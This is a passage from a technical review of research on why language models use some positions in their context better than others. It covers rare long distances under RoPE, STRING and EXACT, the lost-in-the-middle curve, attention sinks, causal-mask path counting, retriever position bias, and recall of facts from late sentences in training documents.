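The paper prints the condition as m ≥ n − S, but every earlier token meets that condition, so neighbouring tokens would be shifted too. The nine-token example requires m − n ≥ S instead.

In their main experiments, An and colleagues set S to a third of the training window and W to 128. With these settings, a token 100,000 places back in Llama 3.1's 128K window gets a distance of about 56,400. The table shows the percentage of four-number tests that each model passed at its full training window. ReRoPE, Self-Extend and DCA are earlier methods that change the distances to avoid those not seen in training.

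| Model | Window | Unchanged | ReRoPE | Self-Extend | DCA | STRING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.3B (An and colleagues' own) | 2K | 56.6 | 62.8 | 60.2 | 74.4 | 84.6 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2K | 69.8 | 77.2 | 83.2 | 80.2 | 97.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4K | 98.0 | 98.6 | 95.4 | 91.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8K | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| LWM-7B | 32K | 31.8 | 25.2 | 29.0 | 28.8 | 50.4 |
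| Mistral-7B | 32K | 52.8 | 54.5 | 54.2 | 64.2 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128K | 66.0 | 53.6 | 65.8 | 72.8 | 95.2 |
| Average | | 67.8 | 67.3 | 69.6 | 73.1 | 85.7 |

On RULER at 128K, STRING raised scores from 66.6 to 81.7 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 53.7 to 84.6 for Qwen2 72B, but Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3 points. On nine tasks from InfiniteBench, a benchmark of long inputs, the average for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 45.3 to 56.9. About 70% of that gain came from one task, looking up a value by its key, where accuracy rose from 2% to 76%. Accuracy on questions about English texts rose only from 13.7% to 16.7%.

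### Whether the gain comes from avoiding rare distances

STRING's success counts against the explanation based on long prefixes, because the prefix stays the same. With the same weights, the model could retrieve information from a text of that length once the distances changed. STRING's success is weaker evidence that the rarity of long distances is the problem.

STRING also makes most long distances much shorter. In a 128K window, tokens more than about 43,700 places back move about 43,600 places closer. That includes tokens 60,000 places back, although this distance isn't rare and occurs more than half as often in a full window as the distance between neighbours. If RoPE models attend weakly to distant tokens for some reason other than rarity in training, shortening the distances would help even if training had covered them all equally. An and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they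 increased the offset S from a fifth to a half of the window, with slower gains beyond a third. A larger offset both removes more rare distances and shortens more of the others, so this result fits either explanation.

The other methods in the table are a partial control. An and colleagues ran them as if each model's window were a third shorter, so they avoid the rarest distances too. Their average scores ranged from 0.5 points below the unchanged models to 5.3 points above, while STRING gained 17.9 points. Avoiding rare distances is therefore not enough on its own, though each method also distorts the remaining distances in its own way, which may cancel some of the benefit. A better test would be to train a model on data in which some medium distances are artificially rare. If rarity is the cause, moving tokens from those distances to longer but more common ones should help.

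The unchanged models also differ in a way that relative rarity can't explain. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B passed nearly every test at their full windows, although their training was equally skewed towards short distances. The number of long-distance examples may matter more than their share. LWM, Mistral and Llama 3.1 did worse, and they acquired their long windows in later training, which probably included far fewer long-distance examples. However, they were also tested on texts at least four times as long. The two TinyLlama models failed with windows of only 2K, so model size or overall training probably matters as well.

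The location of the errors fits the hypothesis better. In 13 open models, An and colleagues found most failures when the number was in the first third of the text, far from the question at the end. In Llama 3.1 8B, retrieval became much worse at distances beyond 90K tokens. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) measured input length as a fraction of each model's context window and found a similar pattern near the limit, where models made better use of information closer to the end. On shorter inputs, accuracy was often lowest in the middle. A general difficulty with long texts probably would not depend on the size of each model's window.

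### A proof about rare positions

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, try to prove that attention to rare positions stays undertrained. They fix a token at position i and an earlier one at position j, and let p(j) be the probability that a training example produces a gradient through the attention score between them. They assume that the derivative of the loss with respect to this score never exceeds B in size, and that the gradient of the score with respect to the model's parameters never exceeds G. After T training steps of size η, they conclude, the average change in the parameters that affect this pair satisfies

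$$\big\|\mathbb{E}[\theta_T-\theta_0]\big\| \le \eta\,T\,B\,G\,p(j)$$

So if p(j) is close to zero, the attention between the two tokens stays close to its random starting value.

The proof leaves out the gradients from all other pairs of tokens. Those gradients matter because a head uses the same query and key matrices at every distance, and RoPE has no parameters specific to one distance. Training at common distances therefore also changes the scores at rare ones, and can improve or worsen them. The bound does apply to learned position vectors, which change only when a training sequence uses them.

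Another problem is that p(j) depends on a token's position rather than its distance from the token attending to it. Mohsin and colleagues assume that p(j) shrinks as j approaches the end of the window, but a token near the end is close to every later token that can attend to it. Making p depend on i − j would fix this, but not the problem of shared parameters. Even then, the inequality only gives an upper limit on how far the parameters move at rare distances, so it can't show that they move further at common ones, which the lemma also claims.

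### Giving long-context tokens more weight

The strongest later test keeps the text fixed and changes how much long contexts count in training. *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies each predicted token by its effective left context, the number of earlier tokens from the same document that the model can attend to.

In their training data with 16K windows, 72.6% of tokens had less than 4K of preceding context from the same document. If every document had filled its window, only 25% would have. Short documents therefore caused most of the shortage at 16K, whereas in SlimPajama with 2K windows it arose mostly because tokens near the start of a window have few tokens before them. Lengthening the window adds few long distances unless the documents are long enough to fill it.

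Their method, EXACT, leaves the loss weight of short-context tokens at 1 and raises the weight of long-context tokens to 1.15 on average. It groups the long-context tokens into buckets by context length and gives the rarer buckets more of the extra weight. If bucket b contains a share $q_b$ of these tokens, its weight is approximately

$$w_b = 1 + 0.15\,\frac{q_b^{-1/2}}{\sum_j q_j\,q_j^{-1/2}}$$

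If two buckets hold 80% and 20% of the tokens, their weights are about 1.125 and 1.25. In the 16K data, EXACT raises the share of total weight on tokens with at least 4K of context from 27.4% to only 30.3%.

Zhu and colleagues continued pretraining seven Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, once with ordinary weights and once with EXACT. They tested the resulting models on RULER and on NoLiMa, a retrieval test in which the question and the relevant passage don't share key words. Both tests covered lengths within and beyond the window used in the continued pretraining. EXACT did better in all 28 comparisons, by 0.8 to 17.9 points, and scores on short-context benchmarks barely changed.

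They also trained Llama-3.1-8B with other ways of weighting tokens, using the same data and amount of training. The table shows the gain over ordinary token weighting in percentage points.

| Tokens with extra weight | NoLiMa, up to 16K | NoLiMa, 24K–64K | RULER, up to 16K | RULER, 24K–64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, same total weight | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Tokens late in the window | +1.3 | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
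| Tokens with long context, all equally | +4.4 | +5.1 | +1.6 | +1.3 |
| EXACT | +5.7 | +6.5 | +2.2 | +2.1 |

Weighting by window position helped very little, perhaps because a token late in the window may belong to a document that has just begun. Most of the gain came from the amount of relevant text before the token.

A separate test measured how much including the relevant passage in the prompt increased the models' preference for the correct answer. When the passage was close to the question, EXACT and ordinary training gave similar results. At distances of 4K to 64K, the increase was larger in the models trained with EXACT. A general improvement in question answering would have appeared at short distances too.

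This is good evidence that the distribution of training signal affects how well a model uses distant text. But EXACT gives more weight to long prefixes, long distances and the content of long documents at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of distance. The effect is also surprisingly large for such a small change in weight. Zhu and colleagues' confidence intervals come from resampling the test results, so they don't measure how much the gain would vary between training runs.

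Llama-3.1-8B already had a 128K window, so the lengths it was tested at, 24K to 64K, were not new to it. Further training on 16K windows may have weakened its ability at those lengths, and EXACT may have preserved more of that ability. Zhu and colleagues did not pretrain any models from scratch, so it remains unknown whether using the same weighting during pretraining would prevent the problem.

### Long documents and long-context training stages

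Developers now usually lengthen the context window in stages. Zhu and colleagues do this on a small scale, training on 500 million tokens in 4K windows, then 500 million in 8K windows and, for their largest models, another 500 million in 16K windows. They cite earlier work on extending models to 128K, which found that the results depend on the number of training tokens, the balance of subjects and the oversampling of long documents. An and colleagues note that good long documents are scarce, so some developers generate synthetic ones.

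A late stage of pretraining can supply many examples of long distances from relatively few tokens. Beam's last stage used 100 billion tokens in windows of 512K. If documents had filled these windows, the stage would have contained 50 billion token pairs exactly 256K apart, half as many as An and colleagues' models needed at a distance of 1,280. Most documents are much shorter, so the true number is probably far lower.

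Some parts of the model may stay undertrained even after such a stage. *LLM2IR* (2026) cites a finding from LongRoPE2, a method for extending the context window, that the higher RoPE dimensions remain undertrained. These dimensions rotate slowly and reach their larger angles only at long distances, so those angles are also rare in pretraining.

However, more exposure to the longest inputs doesn't always help. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) compares two mixes of training examples for models that process images and text. One drew its examples from documents of 32 to 50 pages at their natural lengths, while the other favoured examples close to the 128K limit. The natural mix did as well or better, which suggests that how far a model can use its context doesn't depend only on exposure to the longest distances. The paper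 concludes that models need training across a range of positions and distances.

Training with long windows can also hurt performance on short texts. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), medium training windows generally gave the lowest loss, and the best window was longer for test sets with longer examples. On five benchmarks, performance levelled off or began to decline once the training window was about 16 to 32 times the average example length. This fits the distribution-shift hypothesis, since the best training length partly depended on the test length.

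### Scores of recent models by input length

Retrieval over very long inputs has improved quickly. In the hardest version of MRCR v2, a common test, a long conversation contains eight similar requests and the model must reproduce the response to one of them. In March 2026, AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* reported Anthropic's figures for million-token inputs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.9%.

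OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of September 2026, breaks the scores down by input length.

| Model | 256K–512K | 512K–1M |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

Both models come from the same developer and were scored on the same test, so this comparison is safer than one with the earlier figures. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) warns that MRCR v2 scores from different sources are not directly comparable, partly because OpenAI ran its models at a very high reasoning setting. OpenAI has released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

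Anthropic now uses a different kind of long-context test, ProgramBench, in which a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled version and its documentation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, in sessions of up to a million tokens. This task is closer to real work than finding hidden passages, but a single average doesn't show whether performance falls as the context grows.

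The GPT-6 Astra scores show that a large model can retrieve almost perfectly from inputs of several hundred thousand tokens, so the effective lengths An and colleagues reported in 2024 were not a permanent limit. The scores don't show why retrieval improved. Training on more long documents would improve it if the exposure hypothesis is right, but changes in architecture or better reasoning might too. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, and a model that reasons in writing can copy a distant passage closer to its answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score on longer inputs could likewise reflect the longer distances, the larger amount of text to search, or both.

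Models that score highly on retrieval may still use long inputs less well in other tasks. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models of an earlier generation, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. They became less reliable as inputs grew, even on tasks as simple as repeating a series of words, although models of that generation had near-perfect scores on standard needle tests.

Some products now avoid long distances. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes when its context window fills up and search the earlier windows for details. A requirement stated hours earlier then appears in the context as a recent search result, at a distance that is common in training.

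## Information in the middle of the context

In 2023, Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which held the answer, and varied where that document came in the prompt. Accuracy was highest when it came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle, producing a U-shaped curve. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, names GPT-3.5 and Claude among the models with a severe drop. The rarity of long distances between a fact and the question could explain why accuracy falls from the end of the prompt to the middle, but not why it rises again towards the start.

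There is little evidence on recent models beyond *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), which reported a dip in the middle for shorter inputs. *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading models of spring 2026 as close to saturation on finding single facts in long texts, and scores like GPT-6 Astra's leave little room for a dip. A harder task could still reveal one. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested one such task, placing instructions at five positions in a file that a coding agent always has in its context. It found no detectable U shape (p = 0.94), but the test could have missed a small one.

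### Recalling everything and recalling the latest

One explanation is that models learn the U shape because of what their training requires. People also remember the first and last items of a list best, and Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, borrowed two tasks from research on human memory. In free recall, the model reads a list of 64 random nouns and must output all of them in any order. In running span, it must output only the last n, with n drawn between 1 and 7. If every n is equally likely, the answer always includes the last item, but it includes the fourth from last in only four trials out of seven and the seventh from last in one out of seven.

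GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B were trained from random weights on 100,000 lists, with 25 passes over the data. After training on free recall, all three models recalled nearly every item, so their preference for early items, called primacy, appeared mainly in which item they recalled first. The target lists were in random order, so the training data gave the models no reason to start at the beginning. Models trained on running span showed recency, meaning that they recalled items better the closer those items were to the end.

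A third set of models had to do both tasks, first giving the last n items and then the whole list. When the two GPT-2 models recalled the whole list, their accuracy was now U-shaped, higher for items near the start and end than for those in the middle. Llama still recalled almost everything, though it tended to begin from either end of the list.

The training demands explain only the right side of this curve. The combined task requires each of the first 57 items exactly once per trial, so it needs an item in the middle as often as the first one. The right side may also have a simpler cause, since by the time the model recalls the whole list, it has just written the last few items itself and can copy them from its own output.

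A second experiment was closer to ordinary next-token prediction. The model read a list of 64 symbols, then a few consecutive symbols from that list, and had to continue the series. Accuracy was close to its maximum when the series in training came from anywhere in the list, and also when they came mostly from near the end. When training mixed the two, accuracy followed a clear U-shaped curve in both GPT-2 models and a slight one in Llama.

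In these experiments the models were trained and tested on the same tasks, so unfamiliar inputs don't explain the dip in the middle. It looks more like an effect of limited capacity, which the smaller models use for the positions that training emphasises. A distribution shift would occur if users asked about the middle of a text more often than the training data requires models to use it. How often web text requires this is unknown, and it can't be measured with lists of random nouns.

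To find out where primacy comes from, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other kinds of model on free recall. A recurrent model also recalled early items best and usually started with the first. T5, whose encoder lets each item attend to those before and after it, recalled items about equally well at every position and was about equally likely to start with any of them. This suggests that primacy depends on processing the list from left to right. But the two models differ in many other ways, and a recurrent model has no stack of causally masked attention layers, so its primacy may have a different cause from GPT-2's.

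### Attention sinks

A head with nothing relevant to attend to puts its weight on an attention sink, usually the first token. Researchers disagree about whether sinks do anything else. To measure them, Salvatore and colleagues averaged the attention that the first token receives from itself and all later tokens:

$$\alpha(1) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{i,1}$$

Here $A_{i,1}$ is the weight that token i gives to the first token, and T is the sequence length. They counted a head as a sink if this average was above 0.8, and then disabled the attention layers that contained sinks.

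Accuracy on free recall fell across the whole list, but most for the first item. The change on running span was not significant. On the combined task, the GPT-2 models' accuracy curves were no longer U-shaped, while Llama's accuracy fell only near the beginning. Disrupting attention to some other position instead reduced recall only around that position.

Sinks therefore seem to matter for recalling a whole list but hardly at all for recalling its end. However, disabling an entire layer also removes the effects of its other heads, which could explain part of the drop across the whole list.

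Where sinks form depends on which tokens can attend to which. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare several masks in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. If each token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, sinks still form on the first token of the sequence, not on the earliest token that each token can attend to. If all tokens can attend to a prefix of several tokens, sinks form on every token of the prefix. In each case, the sinks are the tokens whose information can reach every other token, directly or through intermediate tokens.

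### Counting paths through the causal mask

One explanation of primacy is architectural. Information from an early token can reach the end of the text through more intermediate tokens than information from a late token can. Chowdhury calculates the effect for an idealised network in which every token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. An untrained transformer comes close to this because its random queries and keys produce attention scores near zero.

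Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the text's length, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Let the influence density ρ(x) be the share of the final output that comes from around x, scaled to average 1 over the text. After one layer, the last token has averaged over the whole text equally, so ρ(x) = 1 everywhere.

With two layers, the last token averages over intermediate positions z, and each of these has already averaged over everything up to z. A token at x contributes to every z from x to 1, and its share in the average at z is proportional to 1/z. Adding up these contributions gives

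$$\rho_2(x) = \int_x^1 \frac{1}{z}\,dz = \ln\frac{1}{x}$$

The density is 0.69 at x = 0.5 and 4.61 at x = 0.01. A token 1% of the way into the text therefore has 6.6 times as much influence as one in the middle, although every layer gives equal weight to all the tokens it can attend to.

The step from H layers to H + 1 works the same way. After H layers, a token at x has an influence density of $\frac{1}{z}\frac{(\ln (z/x))^{H-1}}{(H-1)!}$ on position z. One more layer averages this over z, and substituting u = ln(z/x) gives

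$$\int_x^1 \frac{1}{z}\,\frac{\big(\ln (z/x)\big)^{H-1}}{(H-1)!}\,dz = \int_0^{\ln(1/x)} \frac{u^{H-1}}{(H-1)!}\,du = \frac{\big(\ln (1/x)\big)^{H}}{H!}$$

For H layers, the density is therefore

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

More layers push the influence further towards the start. With 24 layers, half of the influence would come from the first $5 \times 10^{-11}$ of the text. In a real text of 2,048 tokens, nearly all of it would come from the first token.

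Wu and colleagues prove a more general version. If the query and key weights stay bounded, and the value weights don't make the representations grow without limit, then for any input, the influence of every token except the first approaches zero as layers are added. The proof relies on softmax always giving tokens a nonzero weight, so it never completely blocks a path.

Position encodings that favour nearby tokens work against this. With ALiBi, Wu and colleagues show that influence at distance d after t layers is roughly proportional to

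$$\binom{t+d}{d}\,e^{-md}$$

where m is the penalty per token. The binomial coefficient counts the paths, which multiply with distance, while the exponential shrinks. Influence peaks at a distance of about $t/(e^m-1)$. With the m = 0.223 of their experiments, that is 8 tokens for two layers and 24 for six. Their test sequences had 17 tokens, so the peak for six layers lies before the start of the sequence. Accordingly, their two-layer attention-only models favoured the last position over the first by 7 percentage points, and their six-layer models favoured the first by 1 point.

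### Residual connections and the last token

Large trained models do not give all their influence to the first token. A likely reason is the residual connection, which adds each layer's input to its output, so that a token's own information can pass through the network without mixing with any other. Suppose each layer takes a share α from attention and 1 − α from its own input. A path through H layers then uses attention in r of them, and summing over r gives

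$$\rho(x) = (1-\alpha)^H\,\delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,\frac{\big(\ln (1/x)\big)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}$$

The δ term is a spike at the last token, because that token's information can skip every attention layer. With two layers and α = 0.5, the spike has a quarter of the total influence, and the density everywhere else is 0.5 + 0.25 ln(1/x). The density is 1.65 at x = 0.01, 0.67 at x = 0.5, and 0.5 just before the end.

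Apart from the last token, influence falls from the start of the text to the end. This poorly matches the curve that Liu and colleagues found. In their prompts, the advantage at the end covered a whole document, but the last token normally belonged to the question, not to a document. The formula explains primacy, but the broad recency effect in real models must have another cause.

Chowdhury also measured real networks, using the gradient of the last position's output with respect to each input token. In an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, with 24 layers and an input of 2,048 tokens, tokens at the start had high influence, those in the middle had little, and influence spiked at the end. The ranking of positions by influence had a correlation of 0.99 with the formula's. Removing RoPE barely changed the ranking, because rotating random vectors leaves their distribution unchanged. GPT-2 Small and Medium,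 which use absolute encodings, had the same shape before training.

After pretraining, the middle of the text still had the least influence on Qwen2-0.5B's output, and the ratio between the highest and lowest influence had grown from about 100 to about 1,000. Training also widened the region of high influence at the end from a spike to the last 10% to 15% of the text. RoPE may have contributed to this widening, since it can start to matter once queries and keys are no longer random.

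In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) present a theory that includes all three influences: the causal mask gives more weight to early positions, while residual connections and position encodings give more weight to late ones. They tested it on ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. For the models with ALiBi, they set the content-dependent part of the attention scores to zero, leaving only the mask and the distance penalty. They measured how much attention contributes to each layer's output and predicted the influence of each position.

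The error is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a fraction of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, it was 0.62 for a calculation without residual connections and 0.09 for the paper's own, which includes them. Changing the strength of the attention branch in six models shifted the profile in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

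This is strong evidence that the architecture accounts for much of how influence is distributed across positions. Training data may also play a role, since the mixing strengths come from trained models and could differ with other training. Chowdhury's measurements, taken before training, avoid this problem but cover less of the observed shape.

### Influence and retrieval accuracy

Influence also differs from accuracy. It is averaged over ordinary text, where the next word rarely depends on a particular token far back. A token with little average influence may still be easy to find when a question requires it, because attention can then select it by content. Both Chowdhury and Herasimchyk et al. leave open how influence relates to retrieval.

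The memory experiments show that the architecture alone doesn't prevent good recall from the middle. The GPT-2 and Llama models trained on free recall have a causal mask and residual connections, yet they recalled almost all of the 64 items. Recall may be harder with longer texts and deeper networks.

Chowdhury suggests that low influence could make it harder for a model to learn to use the middle, because the gradients for those positions shrink by the same factor. After a Qwen2-0.5B model trained from scratch for 100 steps, the middle had even less influence relative to the last token. However, each step used a single sequence from a pool of 50, which is far too little training to show what would happen in a full run.

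Hsieh and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Chowdhury, provide better evidence that attention affects accuracy. They estimated the part of a model's attention that depends on position regardless of content, and subtracted it. The model then used information in the middle significantly better, which shows that biased attention causes some of the errors. The bias could have come from the architecture or from training.

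### Moving the answers in the training data

If the training data determines which positions a model uses well, changing where the answers appear in that data should change the model's position bias. Wu and colleagues tested this in small attention networks. Each input has eight labelled items followed by a query, and the model must give the label of the item that matches the query. In the tests, the matching item appears at two positions, with the right label at only one of them, so the score shows which position the model relies on more.

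The table shows accuracy differences, in percentage points, for two-layer models with residual connections. A positive number means the model was more accurate when the right label was at the earlier position.

| Answers in training | Causal mask | Position encoding | First vs middle | First vs last | Middle vs last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | Yes | RoPE | +38 | +39 | 0 |
| First or last | Yes | RoPE | +47 | +43 | −24 |
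| First or last | No | RoPE | +25 | 0 | −28 |
| First or last | Yes | None | +28 | +31 | −1 |
| Middle | Yes | RoPE | −54 | 0 | +54 |

When the training answers were spread evenly across positions, the causal mask produced a preference for the first position but no U shape. A U shape appeared when the training answers were at both ends, even in a network without a causal mask. Models trained with answers in the middle did best there, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues observed.

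Architecture still had an effect. Without a position encoding, the causal mask let the model learn a bias towards the first position but not the last. In one exception, a ten-layer model with RoPE developed a U-shaped curve even though the answers in its training data were evenly spread across positions. It scored 18 points higher at the first position than in the middle, and 15 points higher at the last. Depth can therefore produce the curve without a positional bias in the data, at least in this setting.

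In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) ran a similar test on pretrained language models. A dense retriever turns each document and query into a vector and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Existing retrievers tend to miss documents whose relevant passage comes late. Many have no causal mask, so path counting can't explain their bias. Their training data might explain it, because news articles put the main facts first and the answers in a common training set for retrievers are mostly near the beginning.

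Yu and colleagues generated questions about Wikipedia articles, each answerable only from the beginning, middle or end of the article. They fine-tuned eight models on about 41,000 questions of each kind, and on an even mixture of the same size. Every set had the same distribution of article lengths.

The bias followed the data in all eight models. The table shows how well Qwen3-0.6B, a small generative model turned into a retriever, ranked the right document on a scale from 0 to 1.

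| Training answers | Answer in first 100 characters | Answer after 500 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0.672 | 0.407 |
| End | 0.415 | 0.702 |

With the even mixture, the gap between the best and worst positions shrank to 7% of the best score, compared with about 40% for both models in the table. The average score across positions also rose to 0.655, from 0.546 with early answers and 0.556 with late ones.

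Early and late passages also differ in content, so Yu and colleagues moved the same passage to the beginning, middle or end of its document. For the Qwen3-0.6B models trained on a single position, the passage's location accounted for 67% to 98% of the variation in average scores, compared with 2% for models trained evenly across positions. The models trained on a single position had therefore mostly learned to favour a particular place in the document.

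To learn a position bias from its training data, a model also needs some way to represent position. BERT is an older model without a causal mask, and when Yu and colleagues set its position vectors to zero, training it on early or late answers no longer biased it towards those positions. Some tendencies from before fine-tuning also survived it. In GPT-2, the document's vector was closest to the query's when the relevant passage came last, even after fine-tuning on early answers, although the model's rankings followed the training data.

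These results show that a causal transformer's preference for certain positions isn't fixed, but they don't show how much of the U shape in generative models comes from training data. A retriever has to compress a document into one vector before it receives the question, so the parts it keeps can't depend on the question, whereas a generative model can attend to the individual tokens again when the question arrives. The articles were also at most 8,192 characters long, which is short compared with the inputs of current models.

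Fine-tuning shows that data can redirect a bias, but not that pretraining data created it. Yu and colleagues fed the retrieved documents to the same generative model throughout, so the differences in its answers came from the retrievers. A direct test would train generative models on long documents with evenly spread answers and compare them with models trained on the same number of answers at the ends. If the evenly trained models still did worse on answers in the middle, that would support the architectural explanation.

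### The last items of a short list

Some failures depend on position even when the input is very short. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, a list of four letters and asked for the second to last, without reasoning before answering. The model was wrong 27% of the time. Long distances, unfamiliar positions and diluted attention can't explain errors on a list this short.

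When asked how many items such a list had, the Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters was right 78% of the time, and the one with 9 billion was right 100% of the time. The table shows how often the models correctly named the item at a given place in a list of 20 letters. A random choice from the list would be right 5% of the time.

| Model | Counting from the start | Counting from the end |
|---|---|---|
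| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.9% | 16.1% |

This is almost the reverse of recency in retrieval, where facts near the end are easy to find. The questions in those retrieval tests describe the content of the fact, which attention can match to the text, while the question here gives only a position in the list.

The causal mask may partly explain the difference between the two directions. A model can work out an item's position counting from the start of the list as it reads the item, because all the earlier items are available. The position counting from the end depends on later items, so the model can work it out only once the list is complete. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this requires subtracting one position from another, which may be hard to do in general using attention with RoPE, and that models rely on less reliable shortcuts instead.

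Training makes a large difference too. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions about positions in lists, 70% of them requiring counting backwards, and then tested the models on Python expressions that pick an item from a list. Training a small set of added weights in Qwen3.5-4B raised its accuracy from 17% to 71% on indexing from the end, and from 32.2% to 70.8% on average over all kinds of expression. Fine-tuning all the weights raised the average only to 36.2%, but that run used a fifth as much training data.

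Reasoning before answering helped larger models. The average score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the list questions rose from 63% to 94%, while the smallest models hardly improved. A model that can write out intermediate steps can convert a position counted from the end of the list into one counted from the start.

The most plausible mismatch between training and use here is the task, because short lists are common in training text but questions about the nth item from the end probably aren't. The gains from fine-tuning are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it, since fine-tuning can also help a model work around a difficulty that comes from its architecture. It would help to distinguish unfamiliarity with the task from an architectural difficulty if researchers counted such questions in a public pretraining corpus and compared models trained with more or fewer of them.

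## Late tokens learned only with the text before them

Models can also answer questions from memory, using facts from their training documents that are not in the prompt. Their accuracy then depends on where the fact appeared in the document. Under teacher forcing, a model learns to predict a late sentence with all the earlier sentences in its prefix, but a user's question contains none of that text.

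Take an invented document with the title "Harbour Lights (2023 film)":

1. Harbour Lights is a drama film.
2. It stars Ana Ruiz.
3. Northgate Pictures produced it.
4. It opened in March 2023.
5. It takes place in Lisbon.

Let t be the title and $s_1$ to $s_5$ the sentences. For the fifth sentence, training raises $P(s_5 \mid t, s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4)$, which includes the factor

$$P(\text{Lisbon} \mid t, s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4, \text{“It takes place in”})$$

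To answer a question about the setting, the model needs a high value for

$$P(\text{Lisbon} \mid \text{“Where does Harbour Lights take place?”})$$

The loss on the document directly constrains the probability of "Lisbon" after the text that precedes it, but not after a question about where the film is set. The first probability can reach 1 if the model links "Lisbon" to the film's name, but also if it links it to "March 2023. It takes place in", which the question may not contain. The genre appears in the first sentence, where little besides the film's name comes before it, and a question about the genre would also contain that name.

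### Facts at different places in training documents

In *Where is the answer?*, Saito, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on the summaries of 2,385 Wikipedia articles about films from 2023. The models also trained on 5,493 questions and answers about 1,785 of these films, which taught them the question format. The test had 1,590 questions about 500 of the remaining films, and the models had trained on those films' summaries but not on the questions. GPT-3.5 wrote each question from a single sentence, so the position of each answer in the text was known.

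The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly, by the place of the sentence in the article.

| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 40.9 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 11.7 | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| Llama-2 70B | 65.3 | 27.2 | 24.4 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 44.4 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 17.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.6 | 21.3 | 27.2 | 28.3 | 22.5 | 23.9 |

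Accuracy drops sharply after the first sentence and then stays roughly level. Part of the drop comes from content, because the first sentence of a film article usually states simple facts. To hold content constant, Saito and colleagues swapped the first sentence of every article with a later one, trained new models and asked them about the original first sentence. Accuracy was lower the further that sentence was from the beginning.

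Moving later sentences to the front raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 27.2% to 38.6% on the third sentence and from 22.4% to 37.2% on the fifth. Accuracy on the original first sentences was 67.6%, so the move closed only about 30% of the gap. The content of the sentences probably explains much of the rest.

A synthetic dataset removes most differences in content. Each document lists five languages that an invented person speaks, and training included the same number of questions about each position in the list. Accuracy again dropped after the first sentence, and the effect was stronger with longer lists. Only the first sentence names the person, and the others begin with "His/Her", which could contribute to the drop. The swapped film sentences control for this better, because a first sentence that contains the film's name still contains it after being moved.

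The models had memorised the articles almost perfectly, with a perplexity on the training documents close to 1, the lowest possible value. But when Saito and colleagues removed the sentences before the moved sentence, the models' perplexity on it was higher the later it had appeared in the training document. This is the most direct evidence that the models' memory of late sentences depends on the earlier text.

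Two other explanations fit the results less well. The questions about films were skewed towards the beginning of the articles, but balancing the training questions by position raised Llama-2 7B's average accuracy only from 14.9% to 15.6%. The questions were also not too hard for the model, which answered 90.6% correctly when the article was in its prompt. That figure comes from a more lenient measure, on which the best fine-tuned model scored 50.8%.

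### Training on altered prefixes

If models rely too much on the exact prefix, training them on varied prefixes should help. Saito and colleagues tried three ways to vary the prefixes. They shuffled the sentences of each document, used dropout to hide random earlier tokens from attention, and replaced 20% of the input tokens with random ones while keeping the original tokens as targets. The table shows the results for Llama-2 7B on the original articles.

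| Training | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th or later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.9 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 11.7 | 11.6 | 10.7 | 14.9 |
| Shuffled sentences | 51.6 | 14.7 | 15.6 | 20.6 | 24.0 | 19.8 | 24.4 |
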